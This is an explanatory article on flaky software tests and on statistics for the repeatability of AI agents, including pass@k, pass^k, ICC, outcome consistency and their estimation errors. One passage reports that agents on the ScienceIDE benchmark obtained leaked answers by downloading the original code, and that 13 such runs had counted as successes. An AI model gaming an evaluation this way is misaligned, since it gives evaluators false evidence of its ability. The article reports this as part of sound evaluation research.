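Google and Facebook both take the worst tests out of use until someone repairs them. At Google, a tool automatically quarantines a test that becomes too flaky, so that it no longer blocks releases, and files a bug report. Facebook sends a test's owners a ticket when its flakiness score rises, and if they don't fix it in time, the system stops using the test to check new changes. The owners usually want it back, because it protects their code from other teams' mistakes. While a test is out of use, nothing checks for the faults it was meant to catch.

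The final step is to fix the cause, and some fixes work much better than others. In the sample from Luo and colleagues, developers dealt with 20 timing faults by adding or lengthening a sleep, which made all 20 tests less likely to fail but none fully dependable. Of the 42 fixes that made the test wait for a particular event, 23 removed the flakiness completely, and most of the others left a chance of failure only because the wait had a time limit. All the fixes for concurrency and test order removed the flakiness completely. To repair the apple test fully, an engineer would have the test put ten apples in stock at the start and wait for both sales to finish, and would change the shop's software so that only one sale at a time can update the count.

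### What rerunning until a pass can hide

That last change would repair the product. An engineer who got 9 apples on the first run and 8 on the rerun might dismiss the first result as noise, even though it revealed a real fault.

More than a fifth of the flaky tests that Luo and colleagues classified had revealed a bug in the product. In 38 of the 161 cases, the developers changed the product's code as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a real bug. When a reader asked how often flaky tests revealed product bugs at Google, Google (2016) replied that it kept no accurate count and regarded flakiness mostly as a testing issue.

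Some rules for reruns make intermittent faults very hard to detect. Micco describes an option that lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. For a test that fails 10% of the time by chance, this cuts the false alarm rate to one in a thousand. But if a real fault makes the test fail half the time, the rule reports it only one time in eight. If the fault shows up in one run out of five, the rule misses it more than 99% of the time. Micco says that the rule also encourages developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests.

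Reruns cannot correct a lucky pass if engineers rerun only failures. Facebook found that its engineers trusted a pass but took a failure as a hint to try again. It built this habit into its score, while admitting that it had no good theoretical explanation for the habit. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) identifies flaky builds from rerun records, so it also misses flaky builds that passed by luck and were never rerun.

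Rerunning agents until they succeed can change how they compare. Agent A from the first section always solves the same six tasks out of ten, and agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so both have an average accuracy of 60%. If an evaluator allows up to three attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, A still scores 60% but B scores about 94% (1 − 0.4³). Retrying may make sense in a product that can tell when an attempt has failed, but the score then measures the agent together with its retries.

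### The classical definition of reliability

Engineers also use "reliability" in a stricter sense, which Rabanser and colleagues take from software reliability engineering: the probability that a system will work without failing for a stated length of time under stated conditions. A program that crashes every time it starts has perfect test-retest reliability, because its result never changes, but zero reliability in this stricter sense.

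The period is part of the definition. In the simplest model, failures arrive at a constant average rate *λ*, and the probability of no failure during a time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

A system that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 99% chance of running for ten hours without failing, but only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing.

Reliability also depends on the mix of requests, which engineers describe with an operational profile that lists how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose an agent handles 99% of refunds correctly but only 80% of rebookings. If nine requests in ten are refunds and the rest are rebookings, its chance of handling ten randomly chosen requests without a failure is about 75%. If only half are refunds, the same agent's chance falls to 33%.

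Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons for not applying this definition directly to agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. Nobody can write down the operational profile of an agent that may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. The operating conditions also change, because the surrounding software, the data and the users' behavior do.

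These objections are strongest for general-purpose agents. A company whose agent only handles refunds and rebookings could log its requests, decide what counts as a failure, and calculate a useful probability of failure-free operation for the coming week. A benchmark fixes the tasks, the grading rule and the starting state, which makes that probability well defined, but only for the benchmark's mix of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues offer their measures as a working substitute and want formal definitions to follow. They point out that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects, before it had formal models.

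### Where the comparison with agents holds

Of the 19 order-dependent tests that Luo and colleagues studied, developers fixed 14 by setting up or cleaning the data that the tests shared. An evaluator isolates an agent's runs in the same way, by restoring the starting state before each one. Evaluators can also estimate a rate for each test, as software engineers do, but they have to repeat successes as well as failures. In Facebook's model, a pass proves that nothing is broken, whereas an agent can succeed by luck.

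Quarantine works poorly for agent evaluations. Engineers can set aside a flaky test without losing anything they wanted to measure, because the test is only a faulty measuring instrument. When an agent gets mixed results on a task, the variation may come from the agent, which is what the evaluation measures. Quarantining every task with mixed results would remove all ten of agent B's tasks and none of agent A's. Across a whole benchmark, it would make any agent look consistent on the remaining tasks. A task may also produce consistent results for one agent and mixed results for another, much as *Cross-Project Flakiness* describes tests that are flaky in some OpenStack projects and stable in others.

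The environment or the grader can still be at fault, and evaluators can check both before blaming the agent. They can grade the same finished run several times, and if the verdict changes, the grader is inconsistent. They can also replace the agent with a fixed script known to solve the task, which serves the same purpose as Facebook's simplest possible test. If the script sometimes fails, the environment or the grader is flaky. If it always succeeds, the environment may still be flaky, because an agent may use parts of it that the script never touches.

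A third verdict, "inconclusive", helps to separate these sources. Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, had agents carry out website tests written in ordinary language, such as "Click on ALL NEWS". Their software checks that each step is possible and that it has changed the page. If either check fails, the software records the test as inconclusive, so that an agent's failure to click a link doesn't count as a fault in the website. Evaluators of agents could use the same verdict when a server fails to start, and rerun the task. They would need to set the rule in advance and apply it to successes too. A crash that the agent caused should still count as a failure.

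Repeated runs won't reveal a grader that is wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. A wrong key can fail a correct agent on every run, which makes the results look perfectly consistent. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly, but consistency did not reliably improve.

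Some variation is harmless, in software as well as in agents. In three of the concurrency cases that Luo and colleagues studied, the program could correctly produce several results but the test accepted only some of them, so developers fixed the test by changing its check. A grader that accepts only one of several good answers should be fixed the same way. For some agents, variation is even useful. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use, whereas developers who put a coding agent into an automated pipeline expect the same input to give the same output.

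## How are repeated runs turned into a measure of consistency?

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, the evaluator records *n* = 5 runs and *c* = 4 successes. A benchmark produces one such pair per task, and a measure of consistency combines the pairs into a single score. Some measures estimate the probability that at least one of several runs succeeds, or that all of them do. Others estimate the probability that two runs end the same way, even if both fail.

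### At least one success, or only successes

pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. pass^*k*, read "pass hat *k*", is the chance that all *k* succeed, also averaged over the tasks. If the agent's success probability on a task is *p*, the first chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and the second is *p*^*k*. With *k* = 1, both measures equal accuracy.

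As *k* grows, pass@*k* never falls and pass^*k* never rises. For agent A from the first section, which always solves the same six tasks out of ten, both stay at 60%. For agent B, which has *p* = 0.6 on every task, pass@3 is 94% and pass^3 is 22%.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both measures from the counts. The obvious method, using the observed success rate in place of *p*, gives estimates of *p*³ that are too high on average. For example, four successes in five runs give a rate of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.8³, or 0.512. The bias arises because cubing adds more to the estimate after lucky runs than it takes away after unlucky ones. On a task with *p* = 0.6, the true value is 0.216. Five successes give an estimate of 1, which is 0.784 too high, while five failures give 0, which is only 0.216 too low. The average estimate over all possible results of five runs is 0.30.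 This error raises the scores of erratic agents like B but not of A, whose results never depend on luck.

A better method is to consider all ten sets of three runs that can be chosen from the five. If exactly one run failed, four of the ten sets leave it out and contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.4. All ten sets contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

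This method is right on average because any three runs, chosen without looking at their results, all succeed with probability *p*³. Averaging over the ten choices makes the estimate steadier without pushing it up or down. If choose(*n*, *k*) stands for the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*, the general formulas are

pass^*k* = average over tasks of choose(*c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − choose(*n* − *c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

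With five runs, the estimate of pass^3 for one task is 0 after two or fewer successes, 0.1 after three, 0.4 after four and 1 after five. If *p* is 0.6, the true value is 0.216. None of the possible estimates is close to that, although they average out to it over many repetitions. An estimate for a single task is therefore very rough, and evaluators should rely on the average over many tasks.

The formulas need at least *k* runs of each task, so estimating pass^8 from five runs requires an assumption about how *p* varies between tasks. A common shortcut is to raise the benchmark's accuracy to the eighth power, which assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If some tasks are harder than others, the result is too low.

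### From code generation to customer service

pass@*k* comes from research on code generation, in which a model writes a short program and unit tests check it. According to Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, Chen and colleagues introduced it in their 2021 paper on the Codex model, with an estimator that was less noisy than writing only *k* programs and counting how many worked. The measure suits this kind of work because a programmer can ask for ten programs, test them all and keep one that passes.

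A customer-service agent can't do this, because it has only one conversation with each customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^*k* for such tasks. In the benchmark, a second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent can look up orders and change them in a database. It succeeds if the final database matches the only correct one and its messages contain the information the customer needed.

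The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸) if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had solved the same tasks every time. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

These results are now out of date. GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the benchmark's airline tasks, while Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a newer agent at 83.1%. The newer figure is for a version without the faulty tasks.

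Repeated runs in τ-bench also differ slightly from a pure retest, because the simulated customer follows the same instructions in different words each time. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the customer's to 1. Some of the fall from 61% to 25% may therefore come from agents that handle one phrasing and not another, which a psychologist would count as a difference between parallel forms. Varied phrasing is realistic for customer service, but because of it, a low pass^8 doesn't show how often the agent would fail if the customer used the same words every time.

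### Ratios, agreement and thresholds

A low pass^*k* can mean that an agent is erratic or that it solves few tasks. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by dividing pass^3 by accuracy. The team translated a later version of τ-bench into five languages spoken in Southeast Asia and ran three agents three times on each task. With everything in English, average accuracy was 0.62 and the average ratio was 0.66. With the conversations, tools and company rules translated, accuracy fell to 0.51 but the ratio fell only to 0.62. On the fully translated tasks, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest accuracy of the three agents and the lowest ratio.

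If an evaluator picks a task at random and its first run succeeds, the ratio is the chance that two further runs also succeed. Nguyen and colleagues describe the ratio as the probability that all three runs succeed, but that is pass^3 itself. For *k* = 5, the corresponding ratio in Sediqin and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results from the first section is 112/180, or 0.62.

Tasks that an agent never solves don't affect the ratio. If we add ten tasks that agent B always fails, its accuracy and pass^3 both halve, and the ratio stays at 0.36. This makes the ratio useful on hard benchmarks, although it is based on very few successes if the agent solves hardly any tasks. The ratio still depends on accuracy. For an agent with the same *p* on every task, the ratio for three runs is *p*², so it rises from 0.36 to 0.81 if *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

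Agreement between runs is the chance that two runs of the same task have the same result, whether success or failure. Evaluators can estimate it by counting the pairs of runs that match. For example, four successes and one failure make ten pairs, of which six match, so the estimate is 60%. Agreement is useful only alongside accuracy, since an agent that fails every task also has 100% agreement.

Pass@*k* requires only one of *k* runs to succeed, while pass^*k* requires all of them to. Threshold measures allow standards in between. One from research on mathematical reasoning, G-Pass@*k*, is the chance that at least a chosen share of *k* runs succeed. It can be estimated with the same counting method. If three of five runs succeeded, seven of the ten ways to choose three runs include at least two successes, so the estimate for a threshold of two in three is 0.7. For the same counts, pass@3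 is 1 and pass^3 is 0.1.

A threshold that is too low can reward inconsistency. Agent A succeeds in at least two of three runs on 60% of tasks, but agent B has a 0.65 probability of doing so, because on every task B is more likely to succeed than fail. If all three runs must succeed, A scores far higher than B. Evaluators should therefore set the threshold before seeing the results, based on how many failures users can tolerate.

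### Outcome consistency and its correction

Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and score it as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the observed success rate. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The researchers call the average score over tasks outcome consistency, and combine it with measures of the agent's trajectories and resource use.

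That is the formula in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their preprint of February 2026 had a different one:

1 − (sample variance of the results) / (*p̂*(1 − *p̂*))

The sample variance divides the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of runs, so for *K* runs that end in success or failure, it equals *K*/(*K* − 1) times *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). For any task with mixed results in five runs, the fraction is therefore 1.25 and the score is −0.25, whether the runs split four to one or three to two. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documented the software in March 2026, states that the program clips scores to between 0 and 1, so these tasks all scored 0. In practice, the preprint's outcome consistency was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

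On the project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers acknowledge the mistake and thank Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, who each noticed it independently. The researchers had wanted a smooth scale from 1 down to 0, but the old formula scored every task with mixed results as low as a coin toss.

They say they should have divided by *K* instead of *K* − 1, but this change alone would not have given them a smooth scale. Because each run can only succeed or fail, the variance would then have been exactly *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). The fraction would have been 1 for every mixed task, and they would all still have scored 0. The new formula, (2*p̂* − 1)², works because it also changes the denominator. It expands to 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, the largest value the variance can have at any success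 rate. An appendix to the ICML version still describes the old denominator, the largest variance possible at the agent's own level of accuracy.

The corrected formula is still too generous when there are few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds on every task with probability 0.5, so that its true outcome consistency is 0. Five runs of a task can produce 32 equally likely sequences of successes and failures:

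| Split of the five runs | Sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 0.04 |

The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32, or 0.2. An odd number of runs can't split evenly, so no task ever scores 0, and some tasks look perfectly consistent by luck. In general, the expected score is

true value + (1 − true value) / *K*

The error is largest for the least consistent agents, so it shrinks the differences between agents' scores. For a coin-flip agent, the error falls to 0.125 with eight runs and to less than 0.02 with 64. Evaluators can remove the error by replacing the score with (*K* × score − 1)/(*K* − 1), which turns an average score of 0.2 from five runs into 0.

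The researchers write on the website that they chose their formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate a hypothetical population. That is reasonable for a record of past runs, and it doesn't distort comparisons between agents that all had five runs per task. But people mostly use a consistency score to predict how an agent will behave next time, which requires the estimate. Without the adjustment, a score from five runs also isn't comparable with one from twenty.

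### How the measures are related

Most of these measures are different ways of expressing two quantities, the agent's accuracy, written here as *m*, and its intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that lies between tasks. The total variance is *m*(1 − *m*), so the within-task variance is (1 − ICC) × *m*(1 − *m*). The following identities are an own calculation from the definitions, and they hold for true values, not for uncorrected estimates from a few runs:

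pass^2 = *m*² + ICC × *m*(1 − *m*)

agreement between two runs = 1 − 2(1 − ICC) × *m*(1 − *m*)

outcome consistency = 1 − 4(1 − ICC) × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first holds because pass^2 is the mean of *p*², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance of *p*. The second holds because the average probability that two runs disagree is twice the average within-task variance. The third holds because the mean of (2*p* − 1)² is 1 minus four times the mean of *p*(1 − *p*).

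Outcome consistency therefore equals twice the agreement minus 1. If two runs agree on 70% of tasks, outcome consistency is 0.40. Readers can also work out the other measures from a paper that reports accuracy and pass^2. With an accuracy of 60% and a pass^2 of 45%, the within-task variance is the difference, 0.15, and the ICC is 1 − 0.15/0.24, or about 0.38.

These are the values for agent C, which has *p* = 0.9 on five tasks and 0.3 on the other five. They are also the values for a new agent, D, which always fails two tasks and has *p* = 0.75 on the remaining eight:

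| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ICC | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Agreement between two runs | 100% | 52% | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| pass^2 | 60% | 36% | 45% | 45% |
| pass^3 / accuracy | 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| pass^8 | 60% | 2% | 22% | 8% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

C and D match on every measure that involves only one or two runs, but C is nearly three times as likely to succeed eight times in a row. Long streaks of success come almost entirely from tasks with a very high *p*. C has five tasks at 0.9, while D's best tasks are at 0.75. Accuracy and the ICC do not determine pass^*k* for a large *k*, so anyone who needs it has to estimate it directly.

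### Is outcome consistency independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of raw accuracy, so that people can compare agents of different ability. The identity for outcome consistency makes it possible to test this claim. Consider two agents (again an own calculation):

- One has 95% accuracy and an ICC of 0. Its outcome consistency is 1 − 4 × 1 × 0.0475, or 0.81.
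- The other has 60% accuracy and an ICC of 0.8. Its outcome consistency is 1 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.24, which is also 0.81.

The first agent's failures fall at random across all tasks, while the second agent mostly fails the same tasks every time. They get the same score because the first agent rarely fails. The score is correct, since two runs of either agent disagree on just under 10% of tasks, but it depends on accuracy as well as on how the failures are spread over the tasks.

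Accuracy also limits how low outcome consistency can fall. Even if every task is equally hard for an agent, the minimum is (2*m* − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. Princeton University's overall leaderboard fits this pattern: an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one with 50.3% has 0.55, and one with 80.0% has 0.85. The least accurate of the three scores well largely because it fails so often, and its accuracy alone sets its minimum at 0.44.

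The preprint's denominator was meant to remove this dependence, but it was applied to one task at a time, where it cancels out everything except whether the runs agreed. The same idea would work if applied to the whole benchmark. Dividing the within-task variance by *m*(1 − *m*) and subtracting the result from 1 gives the ICC, which can take any value from 0 to 1 at any accuracy strictly between 0% and 100%. Because of the reliability paradox, however, the ICC can't replace agreement or outcome consistency for someone who wants to know how often a result will change.

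### Counting unit tests as runs

In all these formulas, *n* is the number of separate runs. Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake of setting *n* to the number of unit tests that check a single attempt, and *c* to the number of those tests that pass.

They give the example of two attempts that each pass 40% of their tests. The first passes four out of ten and the second two out of five. Both attempts failed, because a program has to pass all its tests to solve the task, but with *k* = 5 the formula for pass@*k* gives 0.976 for the first and 1 for the second. The second scores higher only because it has fewer tests. A sample of five includes all of its tests, so it always includes one that passes.

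Here the formula calculates the chance that at least one of five tests picked at random from the list passes. It doesn't measure what would happen if the agent tried again. The tests also aren't independent, because they all check the same code, and one missing line can make dozens of them fail together.

pass^*k* doesn't avoid the problem. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Code once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. On one task, the agent's change passed all 644 tests of existing behavior but failed both tests of the behavior it was supposed to add. Counting the 646 tests as runs would give this failed attempt a pass^5 of 98%. Over the five tasks, the agent passed an average of 80% of the tests but solved only one task.

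It is unclear how common the mistake is. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to current practice, but the faulty program they examine is their own. Their main comparison also uses simulated agents, whose scores fell from 0.96–0.98 to 0–0.13 when the researchers counted runs correctly. The five real tasks show that passing most tests is different from solving a task, but each was run only once, so they can't show how consistent the agent is.

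Jiang and colleagues call the corrected measure reliability@*k*, a name that could cause a new misunderstanding. They describe it as the probability that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, but its formula is still that of pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. Agent B, which fails four runs in ten on every task, would have a reliability@5 of 99%.

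## How often do agents fail to repeat their own results?

When an agent attempts the same tasks twice, its results usually differ on between 6% and 26% of them. Few studies report this share, but it can be calculated from figures they do report, such as the number of tasks with mixed results. The studies differ so much in their tasks and rules that the agent with the lowest share is not necessarily the most consistent.

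### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published results from 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model was tested with two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task.

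Each configuration's highest and lowest totals across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9% at its usual temperature, but its totals ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so someone who ran it once could have published any score in that range.

The range tends to grow with the number of runs, since more runs give more chances of an extreme total. The standard deviation, which doesn't have this problem, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time. If a paper reports a rise from 31% to 33% after one run of each version, the rise may therefore be due to chance.

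Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals. Bjarnason and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in five runs (pass@5) and of five successes in five (pass^5) for two of the agents:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

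The last column, pass@5 minus pass^5, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once but not every time. If DeepSWE-preview solves a task on one run, the chance that it also solves it on all of the next four is 15.5/34.4, or 45%. For Devstral-2, the chance is 77%.

Devstral-2's results depended heavily on the scaffold. At a temperature of zero, its accuracy was 63.8% with nano-agent but 35.4% with R2E-Gym. Its pass@5 with R2E-Gym was 60.3%, so in five attempts it could solve almost as many tasks as it solved in one attempt with nano-agent. The 24.9-point difference between accuracy and pass@5 with R2E-Gym is the gap between one run and the best of five, although the paper's introduction describes it as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That gap, between pass@5 and pass^5, must be larger.

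### From the spread of totals to within-task variance

Many papers give only the standard deviation of an agent's total score. That is enough for a rough estimate of how much its results vary on individual tasks. If runs are independent, multiplying the variance of the total by the number of tasks gives the within-task variance. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the standard deviation was 1.5 points:

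within-task variance ≈ 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11

At 34.4% accuracy, the total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226. Half of this variance is therefore within tasks, so the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance between tasks, is about 0.5.

The share of tasks with mixed results, 0.374, provides a check on the first estimate. If *x* is *p*(1 − *p*) for a task, the chance of a mixed result in five runs is 5*x*(1 − *x*). Since *x* is never more than 0.25, 1 − *x* is between 0.75 and 1. The within-task variance, which is the average of *x* over the tasks, must therefore be between 0.374/5 and 0.374/3.75, or 0.075 and 0.100. The ICC is then between 0.56 and 0.67, somewhat higher than the first estimate, and two runs of DeepSWE-preview disagree on 15% to 20% of tasks.

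For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the two methods give consistent estimates of the ICC. The estimate is 0.74 based on the spread of its totals (1.1 points), and between 0.69 and 0.77 based on its mixed results.

The first method is rough because ten totals are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the observed value is 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. For Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where the standard deviation was 1.8 points, the method gives an ICC of 0.07. This would mean that all 500 tasks were about equally hard for the agent, which is implausible. The method also assumes that nothing affects a whole run at once. A slow server could lower scores on many tasks in the same run, and the method would count this as inconsistency on individual tasks.

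### Sixty-four runs of each question

In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues used fewer tasks and many more runs. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. These questions have three levels of difficulty, from those that need at most one tool to those that may need any number of steps. The team also ran eight models 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires models to find and combine facts from several documents.

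On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. Some of the variation between runs may not come from the models being tested. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers, and the researchers did not formally check whether it graded the same answer the same way each time. They also counted any run longer than two minutes as a failure, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure.

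As the second section explained, their estimate of between-task variance does not subtract run-to-run luck. The effect shows in the ICCs that they report for smaller numbers of runs. Without the subtraction, the between-task variance is too large by the within-task variance divided by the number of runs. Starting from the 64-run values for the hardest GAIA questions, it is possible to predict how much too high the ICC should be with fewer runs (an own calculation):

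| Runs per question | GPT-4o, reported | GPT-4o, predicted | GPT-5, reported | GPT-5, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.30 | | 0.63 | |

The missing subtraction causes almost all of the decline. Mustahsan and colleagues recognize that using few runs overstates the differences between questions, but they treat the decline as a reason to collect more runs. They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. If they made the subtraction, the estimate would be about right on average even with two runs, although any single estimate would be noisy.

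For o4-mini deep research, which had only eight runs per question, the correction lowers the ICC on GAIA from 0.62 to about 0.60, too little to change any conclusion.

### Does an accuracy gain need a higher ICC?

The results of Mustahsan and colleagues also allow a fuller test of their rule, discussed in the second section, that developers should trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, both with web search, and the last column is an own calculation from the accuracy and the ICC:

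| Questions | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% → 62.3% | 0.56 → 0.77 | 15% → 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% → 54.2% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 12% → 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% → 44.2% | 0.30 → 0.63 | 9% → 18% |
| FRAMES | 63.5% → 77.3% | 0.74 → 0.50 | 12% → 18% |

On all three levels of GAIA, the ICC rose with accuracy, so GPT-5 would count as both better and more reliable under the rule. But its answers changed less often from run to run only on level 1. On level 3, the case described in the second section, they changed twice as often.

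The ICC fell on FRAMES, so a developer following the rule would not trust the 13.8-point gain. But with 64 runs of each question, random variation between runs gives that difference a standard error of only about 0.7 points, so GPT-5 was certainly more accurate on those 50 questions. It might do less well on the other 774 questions in FRAMES. The ICC can't show whether it would, but a developer could find out by running both models on more of those questions.

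The fall in the ICC on FRAMES points to a real drawback, because two runs of GPT-5 disagreed on about 18% of questions, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. A developer who needs the same answer every time might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 is more accurate.

Small differences in the ICC deserve little weight. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 59.4% and an ICC of 0.745, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 39.7% and 0.756. Mustahsan and colleagues take the more accurate model's lower ICC as a sign that better performance brings unpredictability, but a different choice of 50 questions could easily reverse a gap of 0.011. The figures for each model also imply that two runs disagree on about 12% of the questions.

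### Professional work, scientific code and Java projects

Studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer agents on longer tasks, running each task three or five times. Sediqin and colleagues used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that grades each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Its average pass rate was 19.3%, so a typical single run would show about 17 passes, five more than the number of tasks it passed every time.

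Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. On the median task, scores across the five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks whose grade changed, the standard deviation averaged 0.350.

Sediqin and colleagues then ran five agents five times each on 50 of these tasks. The grade changed between runs on anywhere from 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three newer agents, added later, fell between 28% and 40%.

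The 46% is surprising because the same configuration of Sonnet had changed grade on only 25% of the 87 tasks from which the 50 were drawn. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 should have changed, but 23 did. The make-up of the smaller set doesn't explain the gap. It included all 15 tasks that Sonnet had originally passed, and five of those changed grade in both rounds. The whole increase came from tasks that it had originally failed or partly completed. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so the model, the service or the test environment may have changed between the rounds. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and treat each verdict of "stable" or "varied" as itself a sample.

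*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 hard tasks in scientific software, such as programs that simulate oceans or plasmas. The agent has to repair a fault or write a missing part, and it succeeds only if the program then produces the right numbers. Fourteen agents made at least three valid attempts at every task. Across the first three, 28.0% of agent-task pairs had both a success and a failure.

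Individual agents varied widely around the average. Gemini's result changed on 33 of the 85 tasks, Kimi's on 29, and Astra's on only 8. Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 63.1% of the tasks, so its consistency did not come merely from failing everything.

The one-hour time limit may have made slower agents look less consistent. In the last 40 minutes, Astra gained only 2 points, while Qwen3.8 Max gained 30. An agent that often finishes close to the deadline can succeed on one run and time out on the next, even if it would have reached the same answer both times.

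Leaked answers can also produce mixed results, because one run may find the answer online and the next may not. In an earlier round, Geng and colleagues confirmed 21 cases in which an agent had downloaded the original code, and 13 of those runs had counted as successes. Gemini's built-in web tools had returned substantial content on 71 of the 85 tasks. The team blocked these routes and reran the affected attempts.

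The most detailed record comes from a single agent. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested coding assistants on 16 everyday jobs in Java projects. Each job came with two simulated users, one relaxed and one irritable, which makes 32 tasks. They ran an agent based on GLM-5.1 five times and report how often each task passed its automatic checks:

| Passes in five runs | Tasks |
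|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Exactly half of the tasks had mixed results. The counts give an accuracy of 72.5%, a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 47%. Two runs of the same task disagreed about 26% of the time, and the ICC was about 0.37. These values are rough because there were only 32 tasks, and the two versions of each job are not fully independent. As in τ-bench, some of the variation may come from the simulated users' wording.

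The agent's overall quality score meanwhile barely changed, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. That score averages the automatic checks with five ratings by a language model, which varied less than the checks. The variation was concentrated in unstable tasks that made up half of the benchmark, too many to call a small set, as Podivilov and colleagues do. They chose a middling model to expose such variation, so a stronger or weaker one might well have shown less.

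### Why a recorded pass looks worse on a rerun

Suppose DeepSWE-preview solves 172 of the 500 tasks in one run, and someone then runs it again without changing anything. If its ICC is 0.6, about 45 of the 172 successes will turn into failures and about 45 of the 328 failures will turn into successes, so the total will stay at about 172. But the agent will appear to get worse if someone reruns only the successes, and to improve if they rerun only the failures.

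Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The recorded successes include some lucky runs and the recorded failures some unlucky ones, and the next run has no reason to repeat the luck. With *m* for accuracy, the expected success rates on a rerun are

after a success: *m* + ICC × (1 − *m*)

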